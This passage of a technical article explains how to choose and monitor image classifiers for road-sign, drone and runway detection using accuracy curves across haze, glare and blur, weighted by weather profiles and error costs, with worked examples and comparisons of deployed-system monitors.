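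On most roads, that crossing wouldn't change the choice. At Vága airport, visibility was below 350 m in only 0.62% of half-hours. If a van's sign readings followed the same pattern and 3A kept its 0.4-point lead in the other 99.38%, 3B would need a lead of about 64 points in the thick fog to match 3A overall. That is implausible for two curves that meet at 0.7 and again at 1. However, 3A's lead on clean pictures could be due to chance. If the two networks are equally accurate in clear air, 3B's advantage in thick haze could decide the choice.

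The contrast test probably matters more, because DeepCert's contrast formula imitates the overexposure that low sun causes, and most drivers meet low sun far more often than 125 m visibility. Network 3B did better on that test.

Network 2A had the best clean accuracy of the four simpler networks, but it classified only about eight more of the 4,110 pictures correctly than 2B did, and others overtook it with even a little haze. Network 2B held up fairly well in haze but badly under the contrast change, so an engineer who tested only haze would have overestimated its robustness.

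The most dramatic crossing was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Four simple networks scored between 47% and 53% on clean pictures, and two convolutional ones scored 84% and 85%. Above a blur of 0.7, the convolutional networks lost this lead of more than 30 points and became less accurate than the simple ones. If the trial used the published code's default settings, that blur has a standard deviation of about 1.4 pixels on a picture 32 pixels wide. A picture blurred this much is badly out of focus but far from blank.

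Two classifiers' accuracy curves for a single class can have their own crossing point. Of the two convolutional networks, 6A was less accurate than 6B on cats up to a blur of 0.7, but not at higher blur levels.

### Why one test strength isn't enough

Researchers who study adversarial attacks have met the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified against the size of the change allowed. Most papers had reported this share at only one or two sizes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 recent papers and found that 12 used a single size.

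They then compared four networks trained in different ways to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could change each pixel by 1 step out of 255, the network with ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error, at 38%. At 4 steps it came third, with 68%, and at 8 steps it came last, with 92%. Papers commonly use attack sizes in this range, so the choice of size could have made this network look like the best or the worst.

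Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at more sizes doesn't remove the problem completely. For any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every size on the first list and the other is better at every size on the second. The same is true of haze strengths, because accuracy at each strength depends only on how many images have a higher failure threshold, and those thresholds could fall anywhere. The proof shows only that such cases are possible. Real curves are usually smooth enough for a grid of ten or so strengths to reveal the important crossings.

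Some of the curves bent near the attack size used in training, which could mean that the network had learned to resist attacks up to that size but not much larger ones. An engineer should look for a similar bend in the curve for haze. If a supplier trained a classifier on haze of up to 0.3, a test at 0.3 may make it look more robust than it is.

### Weighting the curves by the weather

The engineer needs a rule that turns each candidate's curves into something comparable. There are four useful ones:

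- **Expected accuracy:** multiply the accuracy at each strength by that strength's share of the operating profile, and add up the results.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest accuracy at any strength within the ODD.
- **Lowest class accuracy:** calculate the expected accuracy separately for each label, and take the lowest.
- **Cost-weighted error:** give each kind of mistake a cost, and calculate the expected cost per reading.

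The next example uses new invented figures for two classifiers, A and B, and for two routes.

| Haze | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Share of readings, clear route | Share of readings, foggy route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 95% | 70% |
| Light | 97% | 96% | 4% | 15% |
| Moderate | 88% | 90% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Dense | 50% | 70% | 0.2% | 5% |

On the clear route, A's expected accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.04 × 97% + 0.008 × 88% + 0.002 × 50% = 98.7%. B's is 97.8%, so A is the better choice. On the foggy route, A's expected accuracy is 95.15% and B's is 95.5%, so B is slightly better.

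It helps to see how much fog it takes to reverse the choice. Suppose there were only clear air and dense haze. A is 1 point better in clear air and B is 20 points better in dense haze, so they draw level when:

share of dense haze = 1 ÷ (1 + 20) = 4.8%

B is the better choice above that share. An engineer without an exact profile may still be sure that dense haze accounts for less than 1% of readings, or more than 10%, and either is enough to decide.

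Changing the ODD can also reverse it. If the company excludes dense haze from the foggy route and rescales the other shares, A averages 97.5% and B 96.8%, so A is better again. But the van must then recognise dense haze and stop relying on the classifier, which leaves 5% of signs without an answer:

| Foggy route | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in all haze | 95.15% | 4.85% | 0% |
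| B in all haze | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| A, dense haze excluded | 92.65% | 2.35% | 5% |
| B, dense haze excluded | 92.0% | 3.0% | 5% |

Using A with dense haze excluded gives 2.15 fewer wrong answers per 100 signs than using B in all haze, but leaves 5 of the 100 unread. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missing one.

The company still checks each classifier against its minimum accuracy before comparing any of these averages. If it requires 90% accuracy at every haze strength it allows, both classifiers fail in dense haze and A also fails in moderate haze. If the ODD includes moderate haze but not dense haze, only B qualifies, even though A has the higher average.

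The area under the curve can't replace expected accuracy, because it counts every strength equally. If each of the four haze levels gets a quarter of the weight, A averages 83.5% and B 88.5%. B comes out five points ahead only because this average assumes that the van takes a quarter of its readings in dense haze. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about AUC-ROC, the area under a different curve and a popular score for yes-or-no classifiers. AUC-ROC amounts to an average loss over an assumed spread of costs, which may not be the costs that the user faces.

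### A drone detector trained on fog

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) give a real example of crossing curves in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They trained the same object detector to find drones, once on clear pictures and once on an equal mix of clear and artificially foggy ones. The detector's scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect missed drones, false alarms and how closely its box fits the drone.

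| Fog density setting | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 (lightest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 (densest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Each detector was trained three times from different random starting points, and the differences in the table are much larger than the variation between runs. The curves cross somewhere between no fog and the lightest fog tested, but there were no tests in that interval, where most real haze would fall.

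The formula from the invented example shows roughly how much fog would justify the fog-trained detector. This detector loses 0.052 in clear air and gains 0.320 at a fog density of 0.09, so it has the better average if fog of that density appears in more than 14% of pictures. The threshold is 30% for the lightest fog and 42% for the densest, where both detectors miss nearly everything and there is little to gain, and few airports have fog that often.

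The answer changes with the score, however. On a looser score, which accepts a box that only roughly fits, the fog-trained detector does 0.018 worse than the other detector in clear air (0.938 against 0.956) but 0.600 better at a fog density of 0.09 (0.829 against 0.229). Its average is therefore higher if such fog appears in more than 2.9% of pictures. An airport that wants to know whether a drone is present should probably use the looser score. Neither score is the share of correct answers, so averaging them over the weather is only approximate.

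Their artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When they spread the lightest fog evenly, the clear-trained detector scored 0.492 instead of 0.373, so the crossing point depends on how the fog is distributed as well as how dense it is. The fog-trained detector was also tested on the same kind of artificial fog it was trained on, and Mohamed and Huang found that the benefit of such training didn't carry over to real fog. An airport would need to check these figures in the field before relying on them.

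Levy Birkental and colleagues argue that an airport might reasonably accept lower accuracy in clear air to protect critical airspace in fog. Expected accuracy can't reflect that preference, because it counts a missed drone as equally bad in any weather.

### When the average is the wrong measure

Expected accuracy is a suitable measure when a system makes many readings, its mistakes do similar amounts of harm, and the engineer has a reasonable estimate of the profile of viewing conditions. One example is a van that reads speed-limit signs and sometimes shows its driver the wrong limit, provided the driver can see the signs too.

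The worst-case rule suits a system in which a single mistake could be a disaster, or one whose future weather is unknown. It also makes sense when bad conditions come in long spells. A van using classifier A will misread half its signs during a morning of dense haze, and its accuracy over the rest of the year does not protect the people on the road that morning.

In the invented example, the worst-case rule picks B on both routes. It would still pick B if dense haze occurred once in ten years, because it ignores how often each haze level occurs. Accuracy usually falls as haze thickens, so in practice the rule compares the candidates only at the thickest haze the ODD includes. A would win if the ODD stopped at light haze, so the choice of limit needs a good justification.

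The lowest class accuracy matters when a good average could hide a class the classifier often gets wrong. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, trained classifiers to recognise birds that often collide with aircraft. Their classifier for small birds was right 92.9% of the time overall, but recognised only 80% of bank swallows and 80% of the combined class of barn and cliff swallows.

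There were only 20 test pictures per class, so 80% means 16 correct. Even if all seven classes were equally easy, at least one would score 80% or lower about 29% of the time. Two classes would score that low only about 4% of the time, so the swallows probably are harder. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, and this error grows with the number of classes. An engineer who uses this rule needs a decent number of test pictures for every class.

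The bird study also shows how differently classifiers of the same design can fall. It used separate classifiers for large, medium and small birds:

| Classifier | Clean pictures | Heaviest artificial snow |
|---|---|---|
| 7 large species | 97.6% | 46.8% |
| 10 medium species | 96.3% | 31.7% |
| 7 small classes | 92.9% | 50.7% |

The small-bird classifier went from last place to first in accuracy. Its lead over the large-bird classifier in snow is within the margin of error, but the sharp drop in the medium-bird classifier's accuracy is larger than that margin. The three classifiers do different jobs, so nobody has to choose between them.

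The same study offers a choice between two complete systems. One is a cascade that tells birds from aircraft, estimates the bird's size, and then passes the picture to the species classifier for that size. The other is a single network that does everything at once. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues put the cascade's accuracy at 90.8% and the single network's at 92.8%, a difference within the margin of error for the 500 pictures they used to test the single network. They tested only the species classifiers in snow. If all 24 kinds of bird were equally common, the cascade could get at most about 42% right in the heaviest snow, even if its earlier stages made no mistakes. The single network might do better or worse, and an airport in a snowy place would need to know which before choosing.

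### Putting a cost on mistakes

Cost-weighted error is the most general of the four rules, and expected accuracy is the special case in which every mistake has the same weight. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a paper on choosing treatments for people, points out that methods that minimise the number of errors generally lead to worse decisions because they ignore how much harm each error does.

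For speed signs, the choice between networks depends heavily on which wrong answer each tends to give. If a network in full haze labels every sign 50 km/h, it misreads 3,360 of DeepCert's 4,110 test signs, but only 21% of those readings are too high, all of them for 30 km/h signs. If it labels every sign 120 km/h, it misreads 3,660 signs, and all of those readings are too high.

Suppose that reading a limit too high costs 10 units and reading it too low costs 1. On the foggy route, A misreads 4.85 signs in 100 and B misreads 4.5. If 20% of A's mistakes are too high and 60% of B's are, the costs per 100 signs are:

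- A: 0.97 × 10 + 3.88 × 1 = 13.6
- B: 2.7 × 10 + 1.8 × 1 = 28.8

B makes fewer mistakes, but they cost twice as much.

The harm from a mistake may also vary with the weather. On the clear route, A's advantage in clear air and light haze prevents 0.99 mistakes per 100 signs, and B's advantage in thicker haze prevents 0.056. B becomes the better choice if a mistake in thicker haze is more than about 18 times as harmful as one in clearer air. Engineers can rarely quantify such harm exactly, but they can often say whether a factor of 18 is plausible.

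### Zhao and colleagues' reliability model

Expected accuracy is a simple version of the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed for estimating how often a classifier will be wrong in use. Their full method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of future inputs. They do this by placing a small bell curve on every recorded input and adding the curves together.
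3. Estimate the classifier's error rate in each cell by trying random inputs from it. If a cell contains examples with different labels, count it as entirely wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's share by its error rate, and add up the results.

In symbols, with Opᵢ for a cell's share and λᵢ for its error rate, the overall error rate is:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Ordinary testing checks only single points, not the small region around each one.

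They first tried it on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49% because the mistakes were concentrated where inputs were common. For a network that reads handwritten digits, weighting lowered the figure from 10.7% to 3.7%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, weighting made almost no difference (23.8% and 23.4%) because the profile was nearly flat. Dong and colleagues note in their later version of the method that the weighted and unweighted figures are equal when all cells are equally common.

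The later version also has a case where the method and ordinary testing rank two networks in opposite orders. Adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's error on the test set from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered its estimated error rate in use, because the network made far fewer mistakes in the cells around the test pictures. Those cells contain small random changes to pixels, so the result doesn't show that the network would do better in fog.

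The method also calculates a margin of error from the uncertainty in each share and each error rate. For the points in the square, the published upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, so with the published variance of 0.000004, the limit should be about 0.9%. Either the calculation left out the square root, or the column labelled as variance contains the standard deviation. Anyone who reuses the method should check this step.

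Images are much harder than points in a square, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao's group compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers before estimating the profile, and examined only the most common cells.

Cells are also too small to hold both a clear picture and a much hazier version of it. Among 10,000 pictures of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two with different labels whose pixels differed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep such pictures apart, cells can extend only about 0.035 from their centre, and white haze stronger than 0.035 changes a black pixel by more than that. A foggy picture of a sign is therefore in a different cell from the clear one, so the method will account for fog only if the recorded inputs include foggy pictures.

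Accuracy-degradation curves avoid both difficulties by replacing the cells with a few bands of haze strength. The sum is the same, but Opᵢ is now a band's share of readings and λᵢ is the classifier's error rate in that band. The engineer always knows the right label, because a 50 km/h sign is still a 50 km/h sign after haze is added to the picture. This simpler version leaves out how the classifier responds to small random changes within each band, which the engineer could test by adding a little noise to the hazy pictures.

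### Testing the choice against errors

On the foggy route, B leads by only 0.35 points. The profile and both curves are estimates, so the engineer should find out how wrong they would have to be for A to be the better choice.

If dense haze accounted for 3.3% of readings instead of 5%, and the other shares grew in proportion, A would match B. Fog at the Dutch stations varied by more than that from one year to the next, so an engineer who took the 5% from one year's records should look at a longer record before choosing B.

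B's lead of 20 points in dense haze could also be wrong. If the other figures are right, B remains the better choice as long as it leads there by more than 13 points. With 450 independent test signs, the margin of error on the lead is about ±6 points, so the lead could be as low as about 14 points, which is still just enough to choose B. With 137 signs the margin is about ±11 points, so the lead could be as low as about 9 points, which is too small to justify choosing B.

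If the engineer tests both classifiers on 4,110 independent signs at each of the four haze levels, and treats all the results as independent, the margin of error on the difference in expected accuracy is about ±0.42 points, which is larger than B's lead. About three quarters of the variance comes from the clear pictures, because they carry 70% of the weight. To determine which classifier is better, the engineer should therefore add clear pictures before foggy ones. On the clear route, A's lead of 0.93 points exceeds the margin of about ±0.50, so the choice of A is sound.

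Both classifiers are tested on the same signs, so these margins are only approximate. The bootstrap gives better ones and can also account for variation in the weather. Each time the engineer resamples the signs, they also sample years from the weather record with replacement, recalculate the profile, and note which classifier has the higher expected accuracy. If B does in 950 of 1,000 resamples, choosing it is fairly safe. If B does in only 600, the two are too close to separate by expected accuracy. A and B still differ greatly in dense haze, so the engineer can reasonably choose between them by their worst case or by the consequences of their mistakes.

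Sampling can't correct an error that affects all the pictures or all the years. If a field check suggests that the artificial haze is too easy, the engineer should correct the haze scale and repeat the whole calculation.

Sometimes the engineer simply doesn't know which profile will apply, perhaps because the company hasn't decided where to use the vans. One approach is to compare the *regret* of each choice, meaning how much worse it is than the best choice for the profile that turns out to be true:

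| Choice | Regret on the clear route | Regret on the foggy route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.35 points |
| B | 0.93 points | 0 |

Under minimax regret, the engineer chooses the classifier whose largest regret is smallest, which here is A. An engineer who wanted the highest accuracy on the worse of the two routes would choose B, which averages 95.5% on the foggy route, compared with 95.15% for A. Minimax regret is usually the better guide if the classifiers have met the minimum, because it accounts for what the company would lose by choosing wrongly on either route. The engineer should choose the rule before seeing the results, for the same reason that the minimum should be set before seeing them.

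### Several perturbations at once

A road camera also meets glare, blur and darkness. To include them, the engineer lists every condition once, with shares that add up to 100%, and gives any common combination a line of its own. Here is an invented example for two more classifiers, C and D:

| Condition | Share of readings | C's accuracy | D's accuracy | Effect on C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
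| Clear | 78% | 99% | 98% | +0.78 points |
| Haze by day | 8% | 88% | 90% | −0.16 |
| Glare | 12% | 85% | 93% | −0.96 |
| Haze at night | 2% | 60% | 55% | +0.10 |
| **All conditions** | **100%** | **95.7%** | **95.9%** | **−0.24** |

The last column shows that D's advantage comes from glare. An engineer who tested only haze would have picked C. The column also shows that haze at night barely affects the result, so a rough figure is enough. The share of glare deserves more careful measurement because a small change in it could reverse the choice.

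Calculating expected accuracy separately for haze and for glare, then averaging the two, would give too little weight to bad conditions. Both calculations include the clear readings, so the average would count clear air twice.

Each strength of haze or glare can have its own line in the table. If a combination is too rare to measure well, the engineer can treat it like a gap in the weather record and check whether the same classifier wins both when C gets every such picture right and D gets every one wrong, and when the reverse is true. In this example, haze at night is too common for that, because it makes up 2% of readings and could move the result by up to 2 points.

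When there are many candidates, it saves time to first remove any classifier that is worse than another candidate in at least one condition and better in none. Each remaining classifier has an advantage over each of the others in at least one condition. Paterson and colleagues concluded from their trials that a single network is unlikely to be the best in all conditions. If the best compromise still isn't good enough, the company can narrow the ODD, pay for more training, or install two classifiers and switch between them as conditions change.

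## Using the curves to monitor a deployed classifier

The curves that helped an engineer choose a classifier are still useful once the system is in service. A *monitor* is a component that watches a deployed classifier's inputs or outputs and can reject a result or raise an alarm. A monitor based on accuracy-degradation curves repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how strong each perturbation is at the moment.
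2. Look up the classifier's accuracy at that strength on its curve.
3. Compare this accuracy with the minimum.
4. Continue, switch to another classifier, restrict what the system does, or hand over to a person.

One simple way to restrict the classifier is to ignore its readings until the van is close enough to the sign. Suppose the classifier's accuracy stays above the minimum up to a haze strength of 0.35. In fog with 150 m visibility, a sign 50 m away has a haze strength of 0.63, so the van should ignore that reading. The haze strength falls below 0.35 once the van is within about 21 m, and the reading becomes acceptable. At 50 km/h, that leaves about a second and a half before the van passes the sign. In 50 m visibility, the usable distance shrinks to 7 m, or half a second, and it would be more sensible to tell the driver that the system has stopped reading signs.

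If haze and darkness occur together, the monitor needs the accuracy measured for that combination.

### A fall in accuracy that needs no labels

The same strength estimates allow a slower check. If the van logs them, the engineer can count how often each haze level occurred in the past month and use those counts as a new operating profile.

In the table of four haze levels, classifier A has an expected accuracy of 98.7% on the clear route. If the haze levels in the log shift to match the foggy route, its expected accuracy falls to 95.15%, and the van misreads nearly four times as many signs. Calculating this drop requires no new labels, because the curve already gives A's accuracy at each haze level and only the weights on those levels have changed.

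This calculation is right only if the estimated strengths are right and nothing except the haze has changed. The first condition is harder to meet.

### Estimating the strength

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a possible failure at this step in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that does far more than classify images. FSD has a component that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. NHTSA's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the problem as that component's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

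According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that may be linked to the problem, one of them fatal. It is concerned that the system missed common conditions such as glare and dust, or gave no alert until immediately before a crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated version of the component might have affected three of the nine incidents. An investigation at this stage does not establish a defect. NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

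An engineer can estimate the strength of a degradation with a separate sensor or from the picture itself. A visibility sensor measures the air directly, so its reading doesn't depend on the scene. The engineer can convert that reading to a haze strength using the distance to the sign. But the sensor can't detect a dirty lens or an out-of-focus camera, and it measures the air at only one place, which may differ from the air between the camera and the sign.

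An estimate from the picture covers anything that affects the pixels, including camera faults. But the perturbation is hard to separate from the scene, because a pale wall can look like fog and a dark street like a badly exposed picture.

Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, tested how well a network can estimate the strength of damage to a video. DRIVE-C contains ten short clips of driving in Michigan and 600 damaged copies, covering 12 kinds of artificial damage at five levels each. The network estimated a health index for each clip, from near 0 (very poor) to 1 (undamaged). A formula gives the correct index for each damage setting, so the correlation between the estimated and correct values measures how well the network tracked the strength of the damage.

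| Damage | Correlation | Average estimate, mildest level | Average estimate, strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Defocus blur | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Sensor noise | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Undamaged clips averaged 0.38, so the network's estimates didn't distinguish slight defocus from none. The noisiest clips got a better score than the slightly noisy ones. In fog, the estimates fell as the fog thickened, but they were already close to the bottom of the scale at the mildest level, which Aher describes as barely perceptible, so a van that relied on them would stop reading signs even in fog that thin.

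The network also gave two undamaged night clips scores of 0.15 and 0.18, lower than those of many damaged clips. It treated the natural darkness as vignetting, a darkening of the picture's corners caused by the lens. Ten scenes are too few for precise figures, and this network was only a baseline for others to improve on.

A companion paper reports much better results. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network on pictures from KITTI, a well-known driving data set, with 12 kinds of artificial damage. It estimates the strength of each kind, sᵢ, and combines them into the health index:

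health = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

The weights w are larger for damage that Aher considers more dangerous, such as 1.84 for an object blocking part of the lens and 1.30 for fog. Fog of strength 0.3 gives a health of 0.63, and a blockage of the same strength gives 0.52. Because the index multiplies its terms, one severe fault can make it low even if everything else is fine.

On other KITTI pictures with the same kinds of artificial damage, the average error in the health index was 0.064. The network also recognised real fog, rain and snow with 84.2% accuracy, averaged over the three. The strength of the weather in those pictures hadn't been measured, so the test doesn't show how well the network estimates the strength of real fog, which is needed to use a curve.

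To check whether the index gives early warning, Aher then increased each kind of damage step by step and compared the strength at which health fell below 0.8 with the strength at which an object detector lost 20% of its score. The detector lost that much under seven of the 12 kinds of damage. In all seven, health fell below 0.8 first, at a strength that was on average 0.47 lower on the 0-to-1 scale.

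That lead is of limited use because it is a difference in the strength of the damage, not in time. A van entering a fog bank might go through the whole range of strengths in a few seconds. The monitor also raised a warning for the other five kinds of damage, under which the detector never lost 20% of its score. A monitor that responds to slight damage of every kind will always warn early. The detector's own accuracy curves would help to show which warnings mattered.

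The health index can't replace the curves, because its weights are the same for every classifier. The network's separate strength estimates are more useful for this purpose.

An engineer can allow for a poor estimator by running it on every altered test picture and plotting accuracy against the *estimated* strength instead of the true strength. If the estimator can't tell light noise from heavy noise, the new curve will be almost flat, because its estimates barely help predict accuracy. The test pictures should contain each true strength in the proportions expected in use, or the average accuracy at each estimated strength will be wrong.

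It also makes sense to look up the accuracy at the high end of the likely strengths. In the earlier straight-line example, underestimating the haze by 0.1 overstates classifier A's accuracy by 6 points. If a van has both a visibility sensor and an image-based estimate, it can act on the worse of the two. A large disagreement between them is also useful to know about. For example, if the air is clear but the images look foggy, the lens probably needs cleaning.

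### Signals from the classifier's own answers

Some monitors track how the classifier behaves instead of estimating how strong the degradation is. One signal is prediction consistency, which is whether the label stays the same as the picture degrades. A deployed system has no clean copy of each picture for comparison, but it can add a little more haze to a live picture and check whether the label changes. If the label changes, the picture is close to its failure threshold.

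The system can also detect some errors without knowing the correct labels, by comparing the answers of two classifiers. When they label the same sign differently, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of signs, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them has an error rate of 6% or more.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests that ran several perception models on the same scenes. In a scene with a partly hidden object, the models' outputs differed little at close range but far more from about 26 to 11 m away. A car at 30 miles per hour covers that stretch in just over a second, so the system would have to react to the difference almost at once.

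Agreement between classifiers is much weaker evidence about their accuracy than disagreement. In solid haze, the two best DeepCert speed-sign networks would agree on every sign, and adding more haze would never change their answers, yet they would be right only 18% of the time. Disagreement between the networks and changes in their answers under added haze can therefore both rise as haze thickens, then fall again when the classifiers have stopped working.

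A third method is to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its average confidence. This works if the classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other levels, but perturbations often break this relationship. The AugMix network in the heavy-rain test was so overconfident that most of the fall in its accuracy would not have shown in its average confidence. In Aher's test, the object detector's average confidence followed its score quite closely (a correlation of 0.90) but gave no warning before the score had dropped by 20%.

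These signals are most useful for deciding when to look more closely. A curve's advantage is that its accuracy figures come from labelled pictures, but it covers only the perturbations the engineer thought to test.

### Confirming a fall with labels

Suppose the engineer suspects from the log that A's accuracy has fallen from 98.7% to 95.15%, and wants to confirm this with labelled pictures. A common formula, which uses a bell curve to approximate the distribution of the number of mistakes, gives a sample of 107 pictures. That should give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

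The formula is unreliable when mistakes are this rare. The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of mistakes:

| Labelled pictures | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 mistakes | 4.2% | 72% |
| 138 | 5 mistakes | 3.5% | 80% |

So 138 pictures are enough, if they are a random sample of different signs from the whole period.

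Comparing readings of the same sign in different weather can keep labelling costs low. A van whose classifier misreads a sign in fog will often pass the same sign in clear weather, and the clear-weather reading can serve as a provisional label for the foggy picture. A person then has to check only the pairs whose readings differ. This method misses signs that the classifier gets wrong in all weathers, so a person still has to label some pictures from scratch.

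Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. If the engineer runs the 138-picture test every week, there is an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by calculating an upper limit on the current error rate that remains valid however often the system checks it.

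Lamaakal and colleagues' controller first looks for signs of change that can be detected without labels, such as a shift in the network's uncertainty. They note that these signals can miss a real change or raise too many alarms, depending on what has changed. When the signals suggest a problem, the controller requests more labels for a random sample of recent pictures. If the upper limit on the error rate is above the tolerable rate, the system stops giving answers or hands over to a person, and it may return to an earlier version of the network or retrain. A waiting period after each retraining keeps it from retraining constantly.

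They report almost no safety violations in tests on hospital tissue images, pictures in different styles and simulated data. None of these is much like a road in fog, but the approach would suit a sign classifier. Its operators would use the unlabelled signals to decide when to pay for labels, then use the labels to check whether the classifier is still good enough.

### Three monitors for a runway camera

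Dario and colleagues provide a useful comparison of monitors, using their network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera picture. It is an object detector, and it counts as wrong on a picture if it misses the runway, places its box too loosely or reports a runway that isn't there. They tested three kinds of monitor:

- An *ODD monitor* checks that the system is working within its operational design domain (ODD). Theirs checked the aircraft's position and angles.
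- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks that a picture resembles the training pictures. Theirs measured brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and rejected pictures with extreme values.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs that the network itself is going wrong. Theirs recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections, and rejected detections outside that range.

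On 2,212 undamaged test pictures, the detector was wrong 20.2% of the time. A good monitor rejects wrong answers (the *safety gain*) without rejecting many right ones (the *availability cost*). These are the results as percentages of all pictures:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
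| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of all pictures and stopped almost half of the wrong answers. The wrong answers they stopped made up 9.7% of all pictures, compared with 8.2% if the same number of pictures had been rejected at random, so most of the safety gain came from rejecting so many pictures.

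The out-of-model-scope monitor caught the most wrong answers relative to the number of pictures it rejected, nearly twice as many as random rejection at the same rate. Of the answers it accepted, 18.1% were wrong. Using all three monitors together lowered this to 17.7% but rejected about four times as many pictures.

The ODD monitor did little better than chance because the detector was wrong almost as often inside the permitted flight path (19.6%) as outside it (22.4%). This result isn't a reason to remove the monitor, since the evidence that a system is safe normally covers only its ODD.

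In a second experiment, they added five kinds of artificial damage to the pictures at three levels. The ODD monitor couldn't detect any of it, because the aircraft's position and angles stayed the same. An ODD monitor with a visibility sensor would probably detect real fog, but it would still miss noise from a faulty camera. The other two monitors gave very uneven results:

| Damage | Wrong with no monitor | Out-of-distribution: wrong / right answers rejected | Out-of-model-scope: wrong / right answers rejected |
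|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mildest | 24.2 | 8.9 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 7.6 |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected about 95% of pictures in the strongest fog, where the detector was still right 71% of the time. Under medium frosted blur, the detector was considerably less accurate, but the monitor rejected only 19% of pictures, the same share as with no damage. The monitor responds to how unusual a picture looks, which is a poor guide to how much the damage reduces accuracy. Accuracy curves measure that reduction directly, so they would show an engineer that frosted blur was the more urgent problem.

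The out-of-model-scope monitor missed most errors under every kind of damage. With the strongest noise, it caught 4.7 of the 81.6 points of error. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for a safety-critical system.

### Predicting errors from the weather

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that, like an accuracy curve, relates errors to viewing conditions. It uses the weather, road type, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and clarity to predict whether an object detector will miss something. The monitor learns rules that people can read, such as one that flags clear nights on city streets when the image is very dark.

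The results were poor. Two standard methods that used the same information, naive Bayes and a decision tree, did no better than rejecting pictures at random. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor rejected only about 3% of pictures, so it reduced availability only slightly. But it caught none of the dangerous misses, in which the detector did not detect a car directly ahead, though the test included only about 11 of these.

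The comparison is also rough. The wrong answers a monitor rejects and those it accepts should add up to the detector's total error rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor. In the published results, this total varies from 39.6% to 47.5%.

Results like these are to be expected, because viewing conditions affect how often a network is wrong but don't identify which pictures it gets wrong. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in moderate haze, an engineer can't tell from the haze level or the curve alone which pictures make up the other 10%. The engineer can use the curve to decide whether the classifier should be working at all in the present conditions, and a monitor of the network's confidence or internal values to reject individual answers.

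### Switching between two classifiers

Paterson and colleagues suggested that an engineer could add a sensor to measure haze and switch networks as it thickens, using the curves to decide when. The invented classifiers A and B from the table of four haze levels show what this could achieve:

| Choice | Accuracy on the clear route | Accuracy on the foggy route |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 98.73% | 95.15% |
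| B alone | 97.84% | 95.50% |
| A in clear air and light haze, B otherwise | 98.79% | 96.35% |

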